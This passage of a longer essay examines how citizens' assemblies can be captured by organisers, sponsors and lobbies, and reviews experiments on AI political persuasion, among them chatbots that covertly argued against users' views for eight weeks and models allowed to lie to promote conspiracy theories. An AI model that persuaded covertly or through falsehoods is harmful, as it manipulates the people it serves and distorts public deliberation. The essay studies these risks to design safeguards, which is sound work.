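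A model can also add arguments that nobody has raised, which could help with the one-sided discussions that Sunstein blames for polarisation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials of a program that did this in ten-minute chats about using AI in health care. The program widened the range of arguments even when it was labelled as an AI. But, like the private prompts on Stanford's platform, it could be used to feed arguments to only one side. Organisers could limit it to arguments from the published briefing.

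Facilitators can be useful without talking much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a model whose instructions were learned automatically matched an expert baseline on how heard participants felt, while taking about 25 percent fewer turns, though the comparison wasn't randomised. Taking fewer turns also gives a model fewer chances to steer the discussion.

In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, half of the facilitated groups shared one assistant, while in the rest each member had their own, whose messages nobody else could see. Both kinds of group made exactly the same share of correct decisions, and participants rated the shared assistant more favourably. A mini-public would therefore probably lose little by making its facilitator post every message where the whole group can read it.

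## How organisers, sponsors and lobbies can capture an assembly

Even if every message a facilitator sends is public, members may face a loaded question or one-sided witnesses. Organisers choose the question and witnesses before the first session, so a sponsor or lobby can gain more by influencing the organisers than by trying to sway a single table of members. DemocracyNext counts 733 assemblies and similar events between 1986 and October 2023. Public accounts of outright capture are rare by comparison, but the count doesn't track failures, and a successful capture would leave little evidence.

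### Who accepts the invitation

Most people invited to a mini-public ignore the letter or decline. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, looked at 343 cases in an OECD database that report an acceptance rate, the share of people contacted who join the pool of volunteers. The median was 4 percent, and nine in ten cases were below 11 percent. Organisers don't all calculate this rate the same way. The organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 joined the pool, so the rate could be 55 or 23 percent.

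A low acceptance rate helps anyone who can mobilise supporters. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 committed followers in Snohomish County, and the 15,000 invitations went to individuals at random. About 17 followers would receive one. If all 17 accept and only 4 percent of other people do, the followers make up almost 3 percent of the pool and can expect one of the 40 seats. Their share of the population would give them about a twentieth of a seat. One member can't carry a vote that needs 80 percent, but a practised advocate could strongly influence a table of people new to the subject.

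Most self-selection is less deliberate. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Jacquet of people who declined invitations. Some had scheduling conflicts or avoided public meetings, while others felt unqualified or doubted that the event would change anything. Even an assembly that meets all its quotas may include almost nobody who thinks politics is a waste of time. *Citizen Deliberation in Germany* therefore argues for quotas on attitudes as well, to include politically alienated people. But a campaigner can lie about attitudes more easily than about age.

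Small groups add ordinary sampling error. The median event in the OECD database had 40 participants. If 60 percent of a population supports a policy, support in random groups of 40 will usually fall between 45 and 75 percent, even before anyone tries to influence them.

### How the lottery works

A computer program usually draws the final panel from the volunteers, subject to the quotas. Suppose 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer for 30 places, and the quotas give each group half the places. A graduate then has a 7.5 percent chance of a place and a non-graduate has 15 percent, so a graduate can double his chance by hiding his degree. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that unequal chances give people an incentive to manipulate the selection.

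Several overlapping quotas make it hard to find any valid panel. Older programs picked people one at a time, avoiding choices that looked likely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested a widely used program of this kind on data from ten assemblies (*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, 2021). In the largest pool, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places. Their average chance of selection was 6.4 percent, but for some it was 0.03 percent or less, which in practice excluded them.

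Flanigan and colleagues' own program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates the fairest lottery over them. It then repeatedly adds the panel that would most improve fairness and recalculates, until no addition helps. It draws one panel at the final odds. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 percent.

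The lottery usually includes only a few of the possible panels, so two volunteers might appear together in all of them or in none. Many different lotteries also give each person the same chance, so details of the code determine which one is used. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes a method that makes every valid panel equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing names at random and redrawing until a panel meets the quotas, but the paper's algorithm is much faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Organisers have no discretion beyond setting the quotas, and the result is as unpredictable as possible, which makes it harder to bribe members in advance. However, individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, although a second version lets organisers set target chances.

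Organisers can run any selection algorithm several times and keep the panel they like best. A public draw would prevent this, and de Azevedo and Gölz show how to carry out their lottery physically in front of spectators.

*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a sceptical reply to Flanigan and colleagues, argues that no algorithm can fix a biased pool and that complicated algorithms may reduce trust. It proposes dropping quotas and counting people who refuse as "absent members". With a one-third acceptance rate, an assembly of 150 would have 50 people present. At the median acceptance rate it would have 6, which is too few for an assembly. Any organiser could still publish the acceptance rate without adopting the rest of the plan.

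### The Irish recruitment failure

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and considered abortion, climate change and other subjects. RED C, a polling company, was supposed to recruit them by going door to door in randomly chosen areas. It found 99 members and 99 substitutes in autumn 2016, but members kept leaving. The assembly's *Selection of members* records 53 replacements.

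In December 2017 and January 2018, RED C recruited 13 new members for the Citizens' Assembly. One recruiter found seven of them by phone, through friends and family. The assembly's secretariat discovered this in a random check, after the seven had voted at a weekend on how to hold referendums (Citizens' Assembly, 2018). RED C audited its earlier recruitment and concluded that the incident was isolated. The seven left the assembly, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, decided that nobody could determine the majority view on four of the questions. On one of these, 52 percent had supported a form of ranked voting. If 80 members voted, that was about 42 votes to 38, so seven votes could have reversed the result.

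The recruiter seems to have been taking a shortcut rather than helping a cause, but the mistake still gave campaigners an argument. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report* (2018) reports that the Pro Life Campaign said the mistake put a "question mark" over holding a referendum on abortion. But the seven recruits had joined only after the assembly had finished its work on abortion.

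An earlier case raised more direct concerns about bias. The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly member replaced after link to pro-choice group emerges* reports that a man lost his place soon after the first meeting because he had once been in a pro-choice group. Members had to confirm that they had not been, and did not intend to become, advocates for any group campaigning on the assembly's subjects. This safeguard depends on members answering honestly and understanding the rule in the same way.

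These cases suggest that organisers should watch replacements closely, because they often have to find them in a hurry. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose replacements in advance. Drawing enough of them in the original public lottery would leave organisers less room to improvise later.

### Who sets the question

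In Ireland, the government chooses an assembly's subject and the prime minister nominates its chair. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ni Shuilleabhain (2026) describes chairing the assembly on biodiversity loss, which met in 2022 and 2023. Civil servants ran the administration, and funding came through the prime minister's department. Parliament stepped back once it had set up the assembly. This was meant to keep government departments from influencing the discussion, but the government had already chosen the subject.

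A remit can look neutral and still exclude the option that critics care about most. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK considered how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The protest movement Extinction Rebellion had demanded a citizens' assembly and a target of 2025, which the remit ruled out. Parliament had recently written the 2050 target into law, so the limit was defensible, but it left members no say in the date.

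Almost every assembly works within a remit that someone else wrote, so counting the cases of capture would mean deciding which limits were unreasonable. Organisers can at least share the power to set those limits. The permanent citizens' body in German-speaking Belgium picks the subjects for new assemblies. In Colchester, England, a pilot assembly that finished in early 2026 let affected communities shape the agenda from the start, according to CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026). That gives more people a say, but somebody still has to decide which communities count as affected.

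### Who chooses the evidence

Members new to a subject may not realise that an important witness is missing. Organisers therefore often set up an advisory group of people with opposing interests to review the briefing and the list of speakers. Extinction Rebellion Scotland sat on the stewarding group of Scotland's Climate Assembly but left in November 2020, complaining that the process favoured the status quo. A walkout can alert the public to a slanted programme, but it can also be a tactic for a group that expects to lose. Organisers should therefore publish the group's specific objection and their own answer to it.

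France's climate convention had three guarantors of its independence. One was Cyril Dion, a film-maker who had campaigned for the convention and later accused President Emmanuel Macron of breaking his promises to it. Dion's commitment may have made him a better check on the government, but a less convincing judge of whether the evidence was balanced. An oversight board probably needs members who want different outcomes, and the sponsor shouldn't be able to dismiss them.

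Publishing the materials lets people outside the board find mistakes too. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018 broadcast its plenary sessions live and made its documents freely available. But outsiders can't insist on another witness, so members need that right. The right would have helped the Snohomish members who wanted to question county staff. Members can do little with it on the last afternoon, so organisers need to leave time between the first witnesses and the writing of recommendations.

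Disputes about witnesses are easy to document, but it is much harder to show that a missing witness changed the result. Researchers would have to randomly assign some groups to hear that witness and others not to.

### When a company consults people about its own products

A sponsor with a commercial interest in the answer has more reason to shape the process. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began running what it calls Community Forums in 2022. Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) explains that the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, would host a large forum on virtual reality for the company, with advice from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta also lists forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, and an industry-wide forum on AI agents in November 2025 with 503 participants in India and the United States.

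Meta decides which topics are suitable for its Community Forums and develops the briefing with the Stanford lab and other outside experts. Between discussions, industry experts answer questions and correct misinformation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports that the 2024 forum asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". That wording assumes that agents should act without being asked and tailor themselves to each user. Participants can say they dislike this, but the question directs their attention to how Meta should do it.

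The forums have real safeguards. Polling firms help recruit participants and the Stanford lab publishes the results, so Meta can't easily bury an unwelcome answer. But publication gives participants no control over the next question or what Meta does with the results. The forums have consulted thousands of people, and Meta says the virtual reality forum played a direct role in one product change, its decision to offer creators "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection.

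After its second forum on generative AI, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says the lab would also hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain what Meta had learned and done.

*Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes the virtual reality forum as an ambitious, near-global process. Ovadya, who had seen it from the inside, thought it a valuable proof of concept but argued that participants needed more power and the public needed to see more of the process. Two years later, reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines prompted the Stanford lab's associate director to write *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025), which argues that small groups still often decide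 in private how AI should behave. A company can consult the public on some questions and settle more sensitive ones alone.

Repeated work with one sponsor could also make the researchers less independent. The Stanford lab has helped run several forums, and Meta's AI staff now do research with the lab on using AI to expand deliberation. Researchers who hope for another project may be reluctant to embarrass the sponsor, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

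Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote that in its collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he adds that Meta paid for the study. This project was separate from the forums and had its own arrangements, so it shows a risk for them but doesn't prove that they have the same problem.

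An assembly can also run without an official sponsor. Youngs (2026), in *Europe's Tide of Citizen Assemblies*, mentions a permanent assembly organised by civic groups in Stavanger, Norway. But civic groups have causes of their own, and officials may feel free to ignore an assembly they didn't ask for.

### Picking the convenient recommendations

A sponsor that doesn't interfere with the members' work can still get the result it wants by accepting only the recommendations it likes. Macron had promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals without filtering them. In June 2020, he accepted 146 of the 149, but what followed disappointed many members. At their last meeting, in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken their proposals into account.

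The Irish government supported all but 10 of the biodiversity assembly's recommendations. A German *2025 review* of citizens' assemblies reports that the Bavarian municipality of Kircheseeon plans to carry out almost all of its panel's 73 recommendations. Such counts give every recommendation equal weight. The ten a government rejects could be the ten that cost money, and a government may support a recommendation in principle without carrying it out.

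Youngs thinks public authorities have become more serious about acting on assemblies' conclusions and less inclined to treat assemblies as publicity. But counting how often officials cherry-pick would reveal little without a measure of how important each recommendation was. Organisers could ask members to rank their recommendations before officials respond, so that everyone can see whether the government rejected the most important ones. A legal duty to explain rejections, as in eastern Belgium, would then put the most pressure on officials when they reject the recommendations members ranked highest.

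### Interest groups and politicians as members

Officials and interest groups might take an assembly's recommendations more seriously if they helped write them, but they might also pursue their own aims in the discussion. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) compared 22 mini-publics with 427 participants to look for conditions under which members' reasoning improved, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index.

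To calculate the index, researchers ask participants to rate how far they agree with a list of considerations, such as that doctors must always preserve life, and to rank the policy options. They then check whether each pair of participants agrees about the options to the same degree as about the considerations. If the retired teacher and a nurse share most of their reasons but rank the options in opposite orders, their pair lowers the score. A pair that disagrees about both counts as consistent, so a group can score well without agreeing.

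The index therefore measures whether members' conclusions follow from reasons the group recognises, but not whether those reasons are accurate. A group that reasoned logically from a slanted briefing could still score well.

On average, the index rose by 0.89 standard deviations, which is a large improvement. It rose significantly in 14 groups and fell significantly in one. Veri and Niemeyer then looked for combinations of features that went with better or worse results:

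- Ordinary citizens' reasoning improved in longer events that began with group-building activities, had little influence on the decision and didn't use voting.
- It also improved when the issue was simple and the group had real influence, as with a plan for a bridge.
- Reasoning didn't improve when stakeholders, people with a direct interest in the issue, deliberated on a decision they could influence.
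- It also didn't improve in short, low-influence events that used voting without group-building. In one, in Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote pushed participants into fixed positions.

Only two of the 22 groups consisted of stakeholders. No group combined voting with group-building, so the analysis can't show whether voting itself does harm or whether members simply needed more preparation. Niemeyer also helped develop the index. The results are a modest reason to invite interest groups as witnesses instead of members, and to delay any vote until members have had time to talk.

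Politicians who sit in an assembly alongside citizens seem to distort it less than one might expect. Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens and 33 politicians. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that the politicians dominated. The politicians leaned slightly liberal, but this had little effect on the outcomes.

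An assembly may also not need politicians as members to have political impact. Courant notes in *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums* that the convention led to the 2015 referendum that legalised same-sex marriage, while the later assembly, which had no politicians, led to the 2018 referendum on abortion.

Värttö, Jäske and colleagues ran a more controlled test in Finland, reported in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public*. They randomly assigned 171 residents of Turku to 21 online groups to discuss transport. Ten groups contained only citizens, while most of the other eleven also included two city councillors from different parties. Support for public deliberation rose by about the same amount, 0.49 points on a four-point scale in the citizen-only groups and 0.44 in the mixed groups. Belief that politicians respond to citizens rose by 0.12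 points in the mixed groups and hardly at all in the others, but the two kinds of group didn't differ significantly afterwards.

In the mixed groups, 77 percent of citizens said the councillors had helped them understand the subject. The councillors may have supplied useful facts, or citizens may have adopted their way of seeing the problem. Värttö and colleagues describe the wider evidence on domination as mixed. Pairing councillors from different parties is a sensible precaution, but it won't help when every party has the same interest in a question.

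### Pressure between sessions

Members of an assembly that runs for several months spend far more time at home than in the meeting room. During that time, lobbyists can write to them, journalists can look into their pasts, and opponents can harass them online. It is hard to know how often such contact happens, partly because members who welcome a lobbyist's attention have little reason to report it.

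Keeping names secret protects members from most of this, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting a campaigner among them. As a compromise, an oversight board could check members' backgrounds while the assembly is sitting, and organisers could release names only after the final vote, with exceptions for anyone at risk. Members could also record any approach from an interested party in a log that everyone in the assembly can read. Because honest contact would be easy to declare, members would have less excuse for keeping contact secret.

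Irish organisers changed the membership of each eight-person table every weekend, which limited the influence of any persistent advocate inside the assembly. They also surveyed members each weekend on whether the discussion was following its norms, as the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium* (2018) describes.

Courts occasionally go further and sequester a jury, housing jurors in a hotel and restricting their news and visitors. This blocks most outside influence, but it is hard on jurors. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent 265 days in isolation in 1995. Many once came to court in black to protest against the removal of some of their guards. The judge dismissed ten jurors during the trial, and the rest reached a verdict in under four hours. The case was extreme, and the quick verdict doesn't prove that they rushed to get home, but isolation gives people a reason to finish quickly. In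 2001, New York stopped requiring sequestration during deliberations in serious criminal cases.

An assembly has even less reason to isolate its members. Courts can compel people to serve, but assemblies struggle to get one person in twenty to accept. If members had to leave their families for weeks, carers and many workers would refuse, making the group less representative to prevent influence that might never have occurred. Isolation for one weekend is more reasonable, and a residential deliberative poll already comes close to it, but it would still cut members off from friends who might have noticed a flaw in the briefing.

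### Fake participants and private chatbots

Organisers of online events have to make sure that each participant is a real person and the one they invited. In 2021, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 open consultation on US internet regulation were fake. One college student had used software to submit 7.7 million of them.

Sortition makes this much harder, because organisers decide whom to invite and a fraudster can't create extra invitations. That protection weakens if organisers recruit from commercial survey panels, where people sign themselves up. The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI program could answer surveys while passing 99.8 percent of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents. A live video discussion is harder to fake than a questionnaire, but a real participant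 could still read out a chatbot's arguments. Organisers can check identity documents, but some of the people already least likely to take part may refuse.

AI also makes it easy to write a different message for every participant. This changes little for an assembly of 40, because a determined lobby could always write 40 personal letters. It matters more for an online poll with thousands of participants, if a campaign can find out who they are. The main defence is therefore to keep the participant list confidential until the event ends.

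A member can also bring in outside influence without anyone approaching her. If she doesn't understand the briefing, she may ask the chatbot on her phone, and its answer may be better than a neighbour's. But nobody else sees the conversation. If many members use the same product, a slant in its answers reaches all of them, as it would with a shared AI facilitator. In an assembly on AI regulation, the company that makes the chatbot may have a stake in the outcome.

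Organisers can't enforce a ban on chatbots at home, and a ban would be hard on members who use them to translate or simplify documents. They could ask members to bring any answer that influenced them to the next session, where other members and the witnesses can challenge it. They could also use the questionnaires to ask which chatbots members used and what for, which would give a first estimate of how common chatbot use is. Organisers would probably still miss some of the chatbots' influence, since people often don't notice what has changed their minds.

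## How strongly AI persuades, and under which conditions

A chatbot's answer can change a mini-public member's mind without her noticing. How much this should worry organisers depends on how far a chatbot can shift people's views. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell an AI system to argue for a position. These experiments show what could happen if somebody slanted the assistant that a mini-public gives its members, though ordinary chatbots can also influence people without being told to.

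### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every shift in ratings against that group.

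The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had performed best in a tournament of 1,154 amateurs. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

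| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. By individual estimates, the best of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

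### What happened when the AI had to slow down

Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

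Hackenburg and colleagues then limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In the first experiment, the AI had written 294 words per reply and sent them in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

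The most likely explanation is that the AI normally persuades better than people because it fits in more claims. The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much they persuaded people. The limit also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. But the researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. Long, instant replies may also work because they leave people less time to think of objections.

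This result matters for a mini-public because organisers can set the length and speed of an assistant's replies. In a typical conversation, an unlimited AI would send a member about 1,900 words, and a limited one about 350. With the limited version, she would have a minute and a half to think between replies, and an outside checker would have a dozen claims to look up instead of 37.

A milder limit might have no effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling it to be as brief as it could while still persuading cut its output from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, and the number of claims by about a third, without detectably weakening the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cut the length of replies by more than 80 percent and also slowed them down. Organisers who copy only part of this design can't count on the same result.

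AI remains a powerful persuader even under the strict limit. The slowed AI moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as championship debaters who had received hours of coaching and about 16 hours of paid preparation. Few organisers would let such a debater argue one side to each member in private, and they have the same reason to refuse a slanted AI, even if its messages are short.

### Training, accuracy and personal details

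Earlier work had already suggested that AI persuades mainly through the information it provides. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 19 models and reports that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single AI-written message. According to a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind much of this research, training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and prompting it differently by as much as 27 percent. Both mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. The same methods tended to make the models less accurate.

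People are poor at noticing inaccuracy. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned a lot as often when claims were false as when they were true. Asking members in an exit survey whether the assistant was informative would therefore fail to detect inaccuracy.

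In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI systems argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies.

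That rule works well against a conspiracy theory because the case for one depends heavily on falsehoods. On assisted dying, though, either side can make a strong case using only true statements. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that accurate claims can still mislead by omission. For example, an assistant that told the retired teacher only about real cases of painful death would pass a fact-check.

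The evidence on personalisation conflicts. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponent, had 81 percent higher odds of persuading them than a human without those details. If the human succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would succeed 64 percent of the time. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information it has. The much larger 2025 study found that personal details added little. Organisers lose almost nothing by keeping members' questionnaire answers from the assistant, but doing so is unlikely to make it much less persuasive.

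### Getting people to act

Conversations with AI can change what people do as well as the attitudes they report on a scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

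Different strategies worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Of the eight tested, giving people information about the issue was one of the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, increasing signing by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, building up from small commitments by 20.6, and a mixture of everything by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

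AI can also persuade people to donate to charity. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Signing a petition takes little effort and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, so neither result shows that AI could persuade people to do something expensive or risky. The results may still matter for assemblies, where voting or volunteering to present a proposal also takes little effort. The test of shorter, slower messages measured only opinions. If persuading people to act depends less on facts than changing their opinions does, a limit that works mainly by reducing the number of facts may give little protection. Organisers could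 also forbid the assistant from asking members to do anything or to commit to a position.

### Comparison with campaign advertising

People's opinions usually shift somewhat when they hear a political argument, so it helps to compare AI with human persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with videos of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person made the case, in two experiments with 19,145 participants. Chatbots increased support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition, while the video increased it by 13.5 points. Chatbots increased opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, and the video increased it by 5.9.

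The wage comparison is the weaker of the two. A technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers had to adjust a figure from one of their earlier studies. The chatbots could also argue at much greater length, with a median of seven turns and more than 600 words. The result therefore reflects the conversational format as much as it reflects AI, although a campaign can't afford to have a person talk with everyone for ten minutes.

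Voters' choice of candidate seems harder to shift. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That was still roughly four times the average effect of traditional ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

Chen and colleagues also found that the same prompt can make one model more persuasive and another less. They tested the 2025 study's instruction to argue with information. It made no overall difference across the four models in their first experiment, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The models differed less from one another, with effects on the tuition question ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. To learn how persuasive its assistant could be, a mini-public has to test the same model and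 instructions it will use.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All these participants had agreed to discuss a political subject. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

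Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A shift that small is hard to distinguish from no effect in a trial of this size. The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Kalla concludes that experiments like those above probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a long political argument. The 21-point result partly supports him by showing that these people were as persuadable as participants in other studies, so stubbornness doesn't explain why the stealth chatbot failed.

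Other writers reach similar conclusions using evidence from outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from only 1.7 percent. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have volunteered their attention. He also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. That last argument is weak, because polls miss for many reasons and an advertisement isn't a conversation. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI's lead over professionals extends beyond the lab, but stresses that nobody can measure this well.

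The other reading of Kalla's result is that everyday use gave people too little exposure to test what a slanted chatbot can do. Someone who mostly wants recipes and help with emails may hardly ever mention economic policy. If the topic came up twice in eight weeks, the experiment measured the effect of two passing remarks. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't argue as fully as one that has been asked for an argument. Timing may also have mattered, since the effect of a remark in the second week had longer to fade than that of a conversation at the end.

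Both readings can be right. The experiment is good evidence that a slanted chatbot changes few minds on a subject its users rarely discuss. To find out whether stealth works when the subject comes up often, researchers would need to vary how often people discuss it.

### Why a mini-public is closer to the laboratory

No experiment has measured AI persuasion inside a real mini-public at anything like this scale, so what follows is an inference. A deliberation resembles the laboratory more than daily life, because the organisers ask people to attend to one subject, give them hours to do so, and often pay them. Elsewhere, the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional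 methods. In a mini-public, the organisers have already covered the cost of reaching people.

A chatbot with a hidden slant on nuclear power would also have more chances to sway the bus driver during an energy assembly. Almost every question she asked there would give it one, while eight weeks of her normal life would give it few. She would have some reason to trust it, too, because the organisers provided it. A stealth chatbot that had little effect in Kalla's experiment could have a much larger effect in an assembly.

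Other features of a mini-public should weaken the effect. Participants in the experiments had nobody else to consult, while the bus driver has a briefing booklet, expert witnesses and other people at her table who may disagree with what the AI told her. Knowledge also seems to help a little. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Organisers could therefore have members read the booklet and hear the witnesses before they use an assistant, though people who already know a subject may differ from those who learned about it that morning.

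Speech may narrow the gap further, because an assistant that reads its answers aloud at a normal pace needs about two minutes for 294 words and so can't make many claims quickly. But spoken conversations can still persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), talking with an AI that argued a policy had not gone far enough moved opinions by about 1 point on an 11-point scale. When the AI argued the opposite, opinions moved by about 0.4 points.

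These studies tested persuasion about policies, candidates, donations and conspiracy theories, so it is less clear how their findings apply to values. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it may be less persuasive when the teacher asks himself how much the sanctity of life should count. But he also can't check a fluent adviser's answer to that question the way he could check a fact.

### How long the effect lasts

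Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

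As with the opinion changes after America in One Room, fading doesn't show that the original change was shallow. Hackenburg and colleagues expected the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans' if the AI had simply overwhelmed people with text. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did (14 percent against 5).

For a mini-public, the timing of the final questionnaire matters more than the ten-month figure. If members of a weekend event consult an assistant on Saturday and answer the questionnaire on Sunday, their answers will reflect its effect at close to full strength. An assembly that meets over several months could close the assistant a few weeks before the vote to let its effect fade. Members could also forget good arguments in that time, so they would need the briefing and their own notes to hand when they voted.

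### Warnings and labels

Telling people what the AI might do is a simple safeguard. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The notice explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a model instructed to change their view on housing policy or another political topic.

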